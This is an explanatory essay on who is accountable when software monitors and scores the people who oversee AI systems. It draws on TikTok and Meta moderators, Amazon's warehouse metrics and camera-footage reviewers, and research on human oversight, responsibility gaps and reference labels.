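# Accountability when AI monitors the people who oversee AI

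## The worker between two AI systems, and what accountability requires

Many organisations that run AI systems employ people to oversee them. A second AI system monitors some of these overseers, measuring their speed, accuracy or attention, and they can lose pay or their jobs over a bad score. When a harmful decision gets through, the overseer is usually the easiest person to identify, because the work logs show who clicked what and when. Whether the overseer is the right person to blame is harder to decide, and depends partly on how the monitoring affected their work.

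TikTok's moderators in London were in roughly this position. *Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026) draws on interviews with eleven current and former workers there, held shortly before the company's layoffs of August 2025. They removed harmful videos with the help of automated detection systems, and their corrections were used to train those systems. Their target was 172 videos an hour, about 21 seconds each, with accuracy above 90 per cent. Human quality analysts settled disagreements over a post, but these cases had recently begun to go automatically to a "performance improvement plan" as well. One moderator described the plan as a way to dismiss people who score below 90 per cent three times in a row. A trade union supported the study, and the figures come from the workers.

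*AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, gives a clearer example of people checking an AI system's decisions. Reporters spoke to 13 moderators for the article. Michael Nkoko, who had worked for a Meta contractor, handled appeals from users whose posts an AI system had taken down. Nkoko said some of the removals "just didn't make sense", and that the appeals added work while the daily quota of tickets still applied.

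TikTok and Meta now employ fewer people in this role. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a turn to "AI-first moderation". Meta staff speak of "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replies that its newer AI systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans when acting on violating content. Even if that figure is right, each remaining overseer answers for more machine decisions.

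### Who stands behind each layer

Up to four organisations can be involved in one moderator's work. The developer builds the supervised system and the deployer uses it. These may be separate companies or the same one. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation and later told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The third organisation is often an outsourcing firm that employs the overseers. Accenture has done so for Meta, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes, and the Canadian company Telus has moderated for both Meta and TikTok. The fourth supplies the monitoring software. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) points out that employers outside the gig economy usually have to buy algorithmic management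 systems from a vendor.

The usual division of information and power looks something like this, though contracts vary.

| Party | Information it holds | Power it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, known weaknesses of the model | Can retrain or withdraw the model |
| Deployer | Error rates, complaints and costs across all cases | Chooses the model, writes the policy, sets targets and staffing |
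| Outsourcing firm | Each worker's scores, hours and absences | Hires, disciplines and dismisses, within the client's targets |
| Supplier of the monitoring software | How the product computes a score | Decides what the product can measure and its default settings |
| Overseer | The case on the screen, and perhaps a personal score | Approves, rejects or escalates one decision at a time |

Workers who see only single cases can act only on those cases, while the people who could slow the whole process down see mostly totals. Outsourcing puts more distance between the two groups. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* argues that technology companies escape accountability by placing responsibility on vendors in countries with lax enforcement. The Decoder reports that Meta's moderation models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. A mistake that a reviewer in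 the middle layer made in a hurry may therefore return to the bottom layer in the next model's output.

### Managing the person and overseeing the machine

The top layer is a case of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign and measure work and to reward or discipline workers. Jarrahi and colleagues describe it as the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms, and they insist that organisations still decide how it works. An algorithm has no purpose of its own, so someone must choose its objective. Someone must also choose whether a recommendation goes to a manager or takes effect automatically. That second choice matters a good deal for accountability because it determines whether a person looked at the evidence before the sanction. In *What if your boss was an algorithm?*, the legal scholar Prassl calls the result an "algorithmic boss" and warns that the way it diffuses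 responsibility is as much a technical problem as a legal one.

Human oversight concerns the AI system that the worker oversees. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper also recommends several levels of oversight, in which a radiologist corrects a single report, a developer watches for declining performance over months, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Oversight at all of these levels is directed at the AI system and the task around it. Adding a monitoring system that scores the radiologist increases supervision of the radiologist, but doesn't necessarily add any oversight of the AI.

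Overseers may approve each decision or intervene only in exceptions. The usual terms are human in the loop, for a person with an active part in the process, and human on the loop, for a supervisor who steps in when necessary. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sharpen the distinction with an idea from computability theory, the oracle machine: a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source and carries on with the answer. Here the outside source is the human. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. This yields three set-ups:

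- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can let the process finish or stop it, and nothing else.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction* there are several real queries, possibly without any fixed limit, and person and machine take turns.

Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner, which can offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several routes to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start. A moderator who upholds or reverses a takedown performs an endpoint action. But a job that requires a click on every case can still be trivial monitoring if the only buttons are "proceed" and "halt". Chiodo and colleagues accept that a person with a stop button has a crucial safety role, but they expect that person to be especially prone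 to fatigue, automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) and a lack of courage to halt the process.

The form of oversight affects what an employer can measure. When a moderator rules on 172 videos an hour, the employer can time each decision and compare it with a reference label, the answer treated as correct. Someone who supervises an automated vehicle may not touch the controls for a long time, so the employer can score little except attention.

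### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose an AI system approves a video that encourages self-harm, and a moderator confirms the decision after twenty seconds. The question "Who is responsible?" could then have four different meanings.

*Causal responsibility* means contributing to an outcome. The moderator's click, the model's classification and the hourly target all contributed, but this alone does not determine who is to blame.

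A person is *morally responsible* for something if it would be fair to praise or blame them for it. This requires more than a causal link, and most accounts also require some degree of knowledge and freedom.

*Accountability* is a relation between people in which one has to explain and justify their conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. It is different from blame. A moderator who is accountable for the video can give a good explanation and not be blamed, while an executive who deserves blame may never have to explain anything.

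*Legal liability* means being subject to a legal consequence such as damages or a fine. A company can be liable without having done anything morally wrong, and each party's legal duties vary by country and field.

Writers on AI often conflate these senses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide them differently, into culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is a duty to prevent harm. Four plain senses are enough to show what is odd about the London case. The moderators constantly had to account for their decisions on individual videos, and could dispute a score. But they had no routine way to dispute the targets themselves, so there was little accountability for the rule that allowed 21 seconds per video. Some saw union recognition, which they had sought for two years, as the way to push back against bad moderation practices.

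### What makes an overseer responsible

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, offers the most useful test of an overseer's position. It starts from the premise that oversight exists to mitigate risk, and proposes four conditions for an effective overseer, each of them necessary and all four together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. It argues that the first three are exactly the conditions of moral responsibility, while the fourth is needed only for effectiveness. An overseer who deliberately lets harm through therefore fails as an overseer but is fully responsible. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context.

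**Causal power** is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, here the AI system, its effects or the risk. A spectator lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Monitoring can erode causal power by leaving the overseer too little time to act. In the extreme case, Sterz and colleagues note, the chance to override lasts a split second and the overseer cannot press the button in time. Monitoring can also erode causal power if a disputed override goes to someone else for the final decision.

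An overseer has **epistemic access** when they know enough about the decision they face to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. The obvious threat to this is lack of time. London moderators had to watch whole videos, mostly at double speed, and had one minute to check the policy guidelines. A quota that leaves no time to look something up deprives overseers of knowledge, just as a bad interface does.

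**Self-control** means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues include the ability to keep paying attention, which exhaustion undermines. One of Gebrekidan's interviewees said that even a bathroom break affected the "utilization" score, and that wellness sessions did not count as working time. Such a score penalises workers for taking the rest that would restore their attention.

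**Fitting intentions** are those that suit the role, which for an overseer means intending to mitigate risk while giving other interests their due. A score gives the overseer another goal. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward accepting AI outputs quickly over engaging with them critically. Paperwork can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may leave a doubtful output alone if they think they cannot justify changing it.

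These pressures do not always excuse the overseer. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as an override that costs a moderator a bonus. A moderator who recognises a dangerous video and passes it to protect a score therefore still meets the first three conditions and is morally responsible for the result. A moderator who never had time to recognise the danger lacks epistemic access and is not responsible. Both may be working under the same quota, and the log may show the same entry for each. The account also allows for shared responsibility, so a deployer that knew of the risk and could have changed the quota is responsible along with the first moderator.

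Measuring overseers does not always do harm. Sterz and colleagues say accountability can support epistemic access and self-control, because people who expect to explain themselves may take more care. They mark its effect on intentions as mixed. Work psychologists also associate feedback with motivating jobs, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes that more satisfying oversight work would make fitting intentions more likely, though no design can rule out bad ones. These expectations come from theory and from research on other kinds of work. They make it plausible that the effect of monitoring depends on what it rewards, but they don't establish how large that effect is.

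### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

Three older ideas describe what can go wrong when people try to assign responsibility in such a system.

The first is the responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the conditions for being fairly held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for normal use, because the manual describes what the machine will do, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. A machine that learns during operation does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that builds its own record of which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision was based on data the vehicle gathered on Mars. Neither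 had enough control to be blamed fairly. Philosophers still dispute whether such gaps exist.

Matthias considered having a human expert verify the machine's output and take responsibility for it, a remedy companies have since adopted, but he dismissed the idea in a footnote. If every machine could have a controlling expert, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. He did not foresee the cheap version, in which one person checks several cases a minute. That person fills the responsibility gap only if they meet the conditions for control, and the speed that makes the checking affordable also makes it doubtful that they do.

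The problem of many hands is different because control exists but is divided among many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected both placing all the responsibility on the person at the top and spreading it over the whole group. He argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and by what they knew and could have done. In a three-layer arrangement, the contributors are spread across several companies, and each company can cite a contract to argue that responsibility lies elsewhere.

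Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame falls too easily on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines a moral crumple zone as a human who takes the blame for a system over which that person had limited control. The term borrows from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on a misleading substitute and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she argues that the story left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had tolerated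 clogged filters for weeks, and the regulators who ignored problems.

Monitoring software may worsen a crumple zone for a reason that did not arise in 1979. It records the overseer's conduct in detail but usually produces no comparable record of how someone set the target. After a failure, an investigator has the record of the overseer's conduct at hand but must search for evidence of how the target was set.

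### Which cases show all three layers

Much of the best evidence on software that manages workers comes from people who supervise no AI. A case shows the full arrangement only if the person's job includes checking, correcting or stopping an AI system, and software measures that person in a way that can lead to consequences. Jarrahi and colleagues describe algorithms in Amazon's warehouses that rate workers' speed and can lead to dismissal, but a picker who moves goods does not oversee AI, so this case shows only the upper layer, in which software monitors a worker. A radiologist who reviews an AI tool's reading of a scan, with no software scoring the review, is an example of only the lower layer, in which a worker oversees AI.

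Only some accounts of content moderation show moderators checking an AI system's decisions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) interviewed 13 current and former moderators in Turkey who reviewed TikTok videos for Telus under strict accuracy targets. Their accounts show that people who removed videos were closely measured, but do not establish that they were checking an AI system's decisions. The same is true of *Behind the "For You"* (Lúcio, 2026), a TikTok moderator's account of relentless metrics and competition between colleagues. Nkoko did check an AI system's removals and worked to a quota, but the account does not mention an accuracy score. The London case comes closest to a worker checking one AI system while being monitored by another, although human analysts, and not software alone, decided which answers were correct.

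Evidence from the upper layer can show how targets change the pace of work, how scores lead to sanctions and what workers do to avoid them. It cannot show how many of an AI system's errors a hurried overseer would miss, because the workers studied do not oversee AI. The harm from rushing also differs. A warehouse worker who rushes may be injured or drop a parcel, whereas a rushed overseer may let through an AI system's error that harms a stranger, who may never learn that anyone was supposed to be checking.

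## Measuring pace: warehouse work

Regulators, legislators and researchers have gathered detailed evidence of how Amazon measures the pace of its warehouse workers. Most of these workers do not supervise AI, so their experience shows only the upper layer. But Amazon also employs people in India and Costa Rica to check footage that the AI in its warehouse cameras could not interpret. Their work involves all three layers, and Amazon times them in much the same way.

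### From a scan to a warning

Amazon divides warehouse jobs into direct and indirect work. Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 workers in Britain for *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*. They explain that people in direct roles handle goods with a scanner and have a target "rate" that an algorithm sets. Indirect work includes moving bins, training new staff and checking for process errors. Scanners capture less of it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on a French investigation of Amazon.

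Each scan tells Amazon who handled an item and when, and software turns these times into several measures. The rate is the number of items a worker handles in an hour. In Amazon's American robotic warehouses, where robots carry shelves to a worker's station, workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for storing goods and 450 for picking them. These figures come from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the committee's majority staff wrote under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. (HELP stands for Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.)

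Takt time is the average number of seconds between one scan and the next. One worker had a target of 13 seconds, averaged over the whole shift, including time spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a machine fault. That is about 277 scans an hour. A worker who loses five minutes to a jammed machine has to fit the same number into 55 minutes, at just under 12 seconds each.

Idle time is a gap in activity, but its definition varies. Amazon told the committee that "unknown idle time" builds up when a worker is logged on but inactive, or has been logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. More than an hour of it in a shift counts as "time off task". In 2020 the company counted time off task from the fifth minute between scans. In France the threshold was ten minutes.

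Amazon compares each worker's speed every week with that of others doing the same job at the same site, and may discipline the slowest 5 per cent. There is always a slowest 5 per cent, however fast the whole group works. Repeated discipline ends in dismissal, although the company says this is rare. In 2020 a worker also had to be at or below half the expected rate to be disciplined, which would have spared many people, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. The French warehouses compared workers with their own past performance. Wolters Kluwer describes an "awareness letter" that Amazon sent when someone's weekly performance fell by more than 10 per cent, or when idle time became excessive.

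A manager usually talks to a worker about idle time before disciplining them. In December 2023 a manager asked one American worker about 48 idle minutes, and the worker said they had needed the toilet several times. The manager subtracted 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34. A person looked at the evidence before imposing the sanction, but the worker had to justify each missing minute. Workers sometimes have to do this long after the event, and Amazon's records show two cases in which more than ten days passed before a manager delivered the consequences. Some workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they keep their own timers or notebooks in case someone asks.

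Managers face pressure too. Some must audit their slowest workers on every shift, using software that lists the audits due. One audit form has a question on whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items.

Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. In its published reply to the Senate report, it says it bases expectations on what the team at a site is achieving in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. The committee calls the denial semantic. A target that moves with the group can fit both descriptions, and it may be harder to challenge than a fixed number. One British worker, Aleah, told Ustek Spilda and colleagues that the robots "don't give you a chance to breathe sometimes". She knew she had to reach an acceptable pace, but did not really know how Amazon calculated it.

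### The French fine and the appeal

CNIL, the French data protection authority, inspected two of Amazon's French warehouses after press reports, and fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) accepts that a business like Amazon's can justify using scanners, but objects to three indicators and to keeping all the data for 31 days. Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, found all three indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, as the trade publication PPC Land reported.

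| Indicator | Trigger | CNIL's objection (2023) | The court's answer (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | Less than 1.25 seconds between two scans while storing goods | It follows storage work to the nearest second | It helps to find storage errors and imposes no speed |
| Idle time | Ten minutes or more without scanner activity | Employees may have to justify any interruption | It ignores shorter pauses and legal breaks |
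| Latency | Between one and ten minutes without scanner activity | Even very short interruptions may need an explanation | It covers only the moments around scheduled breaks |

The regulator seems to have considered what it is like for workers to be under all these indicators at once, never knowing which pause they will have to explain. The court assessed each indicator separately, by its trigger and purpose. By then, according to SecurityWeek, Amazon had already promised to switch off the speed signal and raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes.

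The court did uphold the objection to the 31 days. Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for that long, and the judges called the breach serious negligence. CNIL had argued that weekly totals would be enough for assessing and training staff, and they would certainly be less intrusive. But a worker who has to explain a gap from ten days ago may need the detailed record, because a weekly total cannot show that the scanner stopped when the conveyor did.

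The "Stow Machine Gun" is unusual among Amazon's measures because it flags work that is too fast. The company reasoned that someone who stores an item in under 1.25 seconds has probably misplaced it or done something unsafe. An employer could apply the same idea to people who oversee AI by flagging approvals too quick to have involved any checking.

### Pace and injury

Sanders's staff heard from nearly 500 workers and interviewed 135. The workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, and Amazon supplied 285 documents. The staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon objects to the comparison and prefers to measure its large warehouses against those of employers with more than 1,000 workers.

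Injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell by about 40 per cent in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2020 the company set up an internal research project, Project Soteria, to find out why. Amazon had stopped monitoring work rates that March, paused discipline for slowness and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The project team examined more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees, tested 42 possible factors and concluded that the pause in discipline had helped to reduce injuries. At some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed, which the team thought might be due to stress and fear of dismissal. The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 per cent.

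The team asked to keep the pause while they studied it further. Senior managers refused, and wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". Amazon brought back speed-related discipline in October 2020 for the slowest 3 per cent, but later returned to 5 per cent.

A second study, Project Elderwand, looked at back injuries among people who pick goods from robotic shelves. It set the upper limit at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks, and estimated that staying within it would lower the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1 per cent. Pickers reported much higher rates to the committee. Amazon did not adopt the limit and says a pilot of forced breaks was ineffective.

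In 2022 Amazon had another internal team, Core AI, check Soteria's work. Core AI found no significant causal link between speed and injury. Faster workers in its data were hurt less often, and the team suggested that some people have a higher "intrinsic likelihood of injury", which it called frailty. Amazon cites this review when it dismisses Soteria as unsound, and says it never used the project's paper. It also says its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington State ruled that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous, and Amazon won again on appeal.

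None of this evidence is decisive. So much changed in the spring of 2020 that it is hard to isolate the effect of pausing discipline. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, so delivery speed is a poor measure of the risk to a person who has to pick faster. Core AI's study has a more basic limitation because it measured how fast people worked, not how fast they were expected to work. Core AI acknowledged that a high target might make people rush and get hurt. The study also could not follow individuals over time, so some of its slow workers may have been slow because they were already injured. Injuries are plausibly linked to the threat of discipline, but the size of the link is unknown. For people who oversee AI, the threat of a warning may well matter more than the average speed.

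The committee learned of both projects from an Amazon employee's testimony in the Washington case, not from Amazon's answers to the committee's questions. Amazon had recorded one worker's idle time on a December day as 97.68 minutes, but its research into whether the targets were safe was much harder for an outsider to find.

### When the machine stops

A worker has to go onto a robotic warehouse floor when a drive unit stalls or a dropped item blocks its path. This work is closer to supervising an automated system than picking is, since the worker notices a problem and gets the system running again. It may still not fully count as overseeing AI, because clearing an obstruction is a repair and doesn't necessarily involve judging whether the software routed the robot correctly.

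Wolters Kluwer reports that Amazon gave the French regulator three typical causes of idle time: a technical problem, an employee who needs help with the task, and an unauthorised break. All three appeared as the same blue bar on a supervisor's dashboard. American workers told the Senate committee that machine faults counted towards their takt time and conveyor breakdowns towards their time off task. A manager can excuse such time, as the toilet case shows, but the worker may first have to remember the fault and prove it.

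These accounts come from people who process goods, so they do not show what happens to workers who clear faults on the robotic floor. If Amazon treats fault clearing as indirect work, it may set no hourly rate for it. The person who restarts the robot would then have no rate to meet, while the picker waiting at the station would still lose time. It is unclear whether Amazon measures fault clearers in another way, such as by response time.

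### The reviewers behind the cameras

At some Amazon warehouses, cameras have largely replaced the handheld scanner for storing goods. A vision system known internally as Nike tracks workers, called stowers, as they put items on shelves, and registers where each item went. When the system fails, the footage goes to a reviewer in India or Costa Rica, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022). The reviewer decides whether the stower put the item away successfully and marks its position on the shelving unit, and these answers also help train the system. The Bureau interviewed 33 current and former Amazon employees for the article, including 21 who had been reviewers.

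Chiodo and colleagues would call this endpoint action, because the reviewer answers one question and the answer stands. But the system selects the cases, and a reviewer who sees only the clips it could not resolve cannot correct an item it registered in the wrong place with high confidence. Amazon told the Bureau that its algorithm was 95 per cent accurate and that the remaining cases needed manual checks. The clips that reviewers see are presumably harder than average, yet they had to get between 95 and 99.5 per cent of them right. The Bureau doesn't report how Amazon determined the correct answer.

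Clips lasted from two seconds to two minutes, and some reviewers handled as many as 8,000 a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that would leave less than three and a half seconds per clip. An on-screen timer showed how long the reviewer was taking. One internal document ranked 25 reviewers by takt time, from 5.7 seconds for the fastest to 13 for the slowest, with the bottom four names in red. Software also logged inactivity outside scheduled breaks. Reviewers who missed the targets could be retrained, disciplined or dismissed. One reviewer, Nitara, failed probation over accuracy.

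Several reviewers described headaches, eye pain or worsening eyesight. "If you even give a little gap, your takt will increase," said Prisha, a former reviewer. Such strain wears down the self-control that Sterz and colleagues expect of an overseer. Jiyan, however, thought the targets were manageable and minded the monotony more. Amazon said the Bureau had chosen a few unrepresentative anecdotes, and that its software encourages reviewers to take short breaks.

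A reviewer's mistake could harm a stower in at least two ways. If the reviewer marks the wrong shelf position, Amazon's stock record is wrong, and the error might count against the stower or delay a picker later. A reviewer could also harm a stower more directly, by wrongly reporting them for misconduct. Two former employees told the Bureau that reviewers could report stowers who broke Amazon's rules on camera, known as "stow etiquette" issues. Jade, a former supervisor in California, said the camera system generated many of the error reports she reviewed, with photographs attached, and that enough errors could lead to a disciplinary write-up.

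The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found no stower whom Amazon had punished because of a reviewer's mistake. Amazon denied using the Nike system to coach staff about stow etiquette, and said the cameras were only for tracking stock. That denial conflicts with Jade's account, and the published evidence does not show which is correct.

A stower in that position would find it hard to object. Only one of the nine stowers the Bureau interviewed knew that footage might go abroad for review, and some reviewers did not know how Amazon used their answers. Stowers and reviewers both had to answer to managers but could not question each other. Amazon ran the warehouses and the vision system and employed the reviewers, so outsourcing does not explain this. The company could have shown a stower the clip and the reviewer's decision, and let the stower contest both.

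These accounts are now four years old. Ustek Spilda and colleagues still listed the Nike system among Amazon's warehouse technology in 2024, but the share of cases sent to human reviewers may have changed a great deal as the system learned from their answers.

### What a takt time leaves out

Amazon's ranking recorded that one reviewer took 13 seconds a clip and another took 5.7, but not why. The slower reviewer may have been distracted, had longer clips, or replayed the moment when a hand hid the item from the camera. A fast answer is just as ambiguous. Someone who recognises the correct shelf at once and someone who guesses can take the same time, and if the guess is correct, they also get the same accuracy score.

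The record also doesn't show how sure each reviewer was. Reviewers submit a shelf position whether they are certain or barely sure, so the engineers who train the system on those positions can't tell which answers to check again. Managers also can't tell whether an error came from carelessness or from footage that nobody could have judged in the time allowed.

Some of the most useful supervision involves spotting problems that affect many clips. Suppose a reviewer notices that failures keep coming from the same station and suspects that a camera has slipped. Reporting it could prevent hundreds of bad clips, but unless Amazon has given reviewers a way to log the report as work, the two minutes it takes will appear in the data as inactivity.

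## Measuring agreement: content moderation

Amazon's camera reviewers had to be accurate as well as fast. Scoring accuracy requires deciding what the right answer was, and social media companies have published more than Amazon about how they do this. A moderator's accuracy score is the share of their decisions that match a reference label, which may come from a colleague, an expert or a majority vote. The score therefore measures agreement with the label, and a moderator who decides a case correctly is marked wrong if the label is wrong.

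### One post, from first check to training data

Suppose someone posts a joke in which they call themselves a racial slur. Together, Meta's and TikTok's descriptions of how they moderate content cover most of what would happen next.

At Meta, an AI system checks a post first. The company said in 2024 that most posts either clearly break its rules or clearly don't, and that these are simple to identify. Slurs are harder to judge, and Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a word that is hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another. When the system's result is uncertain, it sends the post to a human reviewer.

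Automation also assigns each post to a reviewer based on language and subject, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. It then orders the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so a viral threat would probably be reviewed before a joke among friends.

The reviewer leaves the post up, takes it down or passes it to a specialist. Whether this counts as overseeing AI depends on why the post reached the reviewer. If the software was uncertain, the reviewer makes a decision the software left open. If the software removed the post and the user appealed, the reviewer checks its decision, as Nkoko did at Meta's contractor.

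Meta regularly audits a sample of reviewers' decisions, partly to find gaps in its policies, according to its *Helping reviewers make the right calls*. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes the usual audit methods. A quality team can review a sample of finished decisions again. It can also add posts with known answers to the ordinary queue, although these must look exactly like live cases and may be out of date. Finally, it can study appeals, which takes little extra work because someone has to decide them anyway, but appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals.

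TSPA separates errors into wrongful action, wrongful inaction, the wrong action or policy, and technical errors, in which the reviewer decided correctly on the information available but something else went wrong. A score that only counts matches weights all of these equally. It also gives wrongly banning a business that depends on the platform the same weight as wrongly banning an account nobody has used for years.

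If the reviewer leaves the joke up and the auditor thinks it should come down, the reviewer's score falls. Meta also trains its technology on every decision its reviewers make. Since Meta audits only a sample, most of those decisions presumably reach the training data unchecked.

According to a job advertisement, the work of TikTok's Safety Model Operations team includes daily audits, checks on labelling accuracy and improving the performance of AI models. Having one team do all this is efficient, since a bad label harms both the moderator's score and the model. But if the team misreads a policy, it can mark down moderators who read it correctly and train the model on the misreading.

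### Who decides the right answer

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful methods, which is based on a hierarchy of trust. Policy experts write the rules and make the final decision on what they mean. Below them, highly trained specialists label a "golden set" of examples. Pinterest uses this set to score the lower levels, which include both the large human workforce and the large language models (LLMs) that do the same job. The LLMs performed about as well as a single non-expert human, and less well than the specialists.

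Tian and colleagues measure consistency separately from correctness. For consistency they use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters when violations are rare. Two moderators who each remove 5 per cent of posts at random will agree on 90.5 per cent. Their kappa is zero, but they would meet a 90 per cent agreement target. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the labellers are right. Tian and colleagues conclude that labellers who agree with each other but not with the golden set are all making the same mistake.

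A majority vote can't detect that problem. The social app Jodel uses posts on which its moderators were unanimous as "control tasks" for the rest of the team, according to its *Quick Guide to Moderation*. A moderator who disagrees with the majority drops in rank, even if they are the first to notice that the majority is wrong. The guide describes how people are scored, so it illustrates only the upper layer.

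People outside the company may give a different answer again. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can take a moderation decision to an independent dispute body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they resolved. Social Media Today reports that, by TikTok's own figures, 97.6 per cent of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", a phrase that does not specify who confirmed them. Both figures can be accurate. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so the 52 per cent is not a general error rate, and TikTok's figure covers only the posts it acted on, not those it missed.

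A moderation decision can have more than one right answer. O'Herlihy and Català, who both work at Reddit, studied more than 193,000 of its past moderation decisions in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026). They had one AI model propose a decision and a second check whether the written rules could support it. In a sample weighted towards contested cases, the first model's decision differed from the human label 6,760 times, and an ordinary accuracy score would have counted each difference as an error. The second model found that the rules supported the first model's decision in 80.6 per cent of these cases.

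Conversely, in about 6 per cent of cases the model matched the human label, but the auditing model found no support for the answer in the rules. These results depend on the auditing model's reading of the rules, and human moderators may have been applying a community's unwritten norms. O'Herlihy and Català were scoring a model, not a workforce, but a human moderator faces the same difficulty when a quality analyst has to mark one of two defensible answers as wrong.

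### How a label can repeat the AI's mistake

If an auditor sees the AI system's answer before giving their own, the reference label may not be independent. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 paid annotators, who assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by an LLM and others saw none. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but people who saw them adopted many of them and felt more confident. When the researchers scored the LLM against these labels, its measured performance rose significantly. The experiment shows that the labels moved towards the model's, but it can't show that they got worse, because the task was subjective.

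In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) found an even larger shift among reviewers of AI-generated video advertisements. When reviewers could see an AI system's findings, a majority said the product looked wrong in 58 per cent of scenes. Two reviewers later saw the same advertisements without the findings and said the product looked wrong in an average of 26 per cent of scenes. One of the two had also reviewed the advertisements with the findings, and that reviewer's rate fell from 57 per cent with them to 19 per cent without.

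An auditor who works without the AI's answer gives a more independent label but may also miss more faults. In the session without findings, that same reviewer found faults in 25 per cent of scenes in the first third but only 12 per cent in the last. The reviewer may have passed over some real faults. Agarwaal and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the extra marks were correct, because nobody had labelled those scenes independently.

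Training can have a similar effect even when no one sees the AI's answer. A model trained on moderators' decisions can pick up their misreading of a rule, and an auditor who learned the job from the same moderators may well share it.

### The London scores

TikTok's London moderators were given a target of 172 videos an hour, or 1,376 over eight hours, which replaced an earlier target of 1,000 a day. The new target allowed 21 seconds for each video, enough to watch about 42 seconds of footage at double speed, with no time left to decide. Using the full minute allowed for checking the guidelines took as long as reviewing nearly three videos at the target rate.

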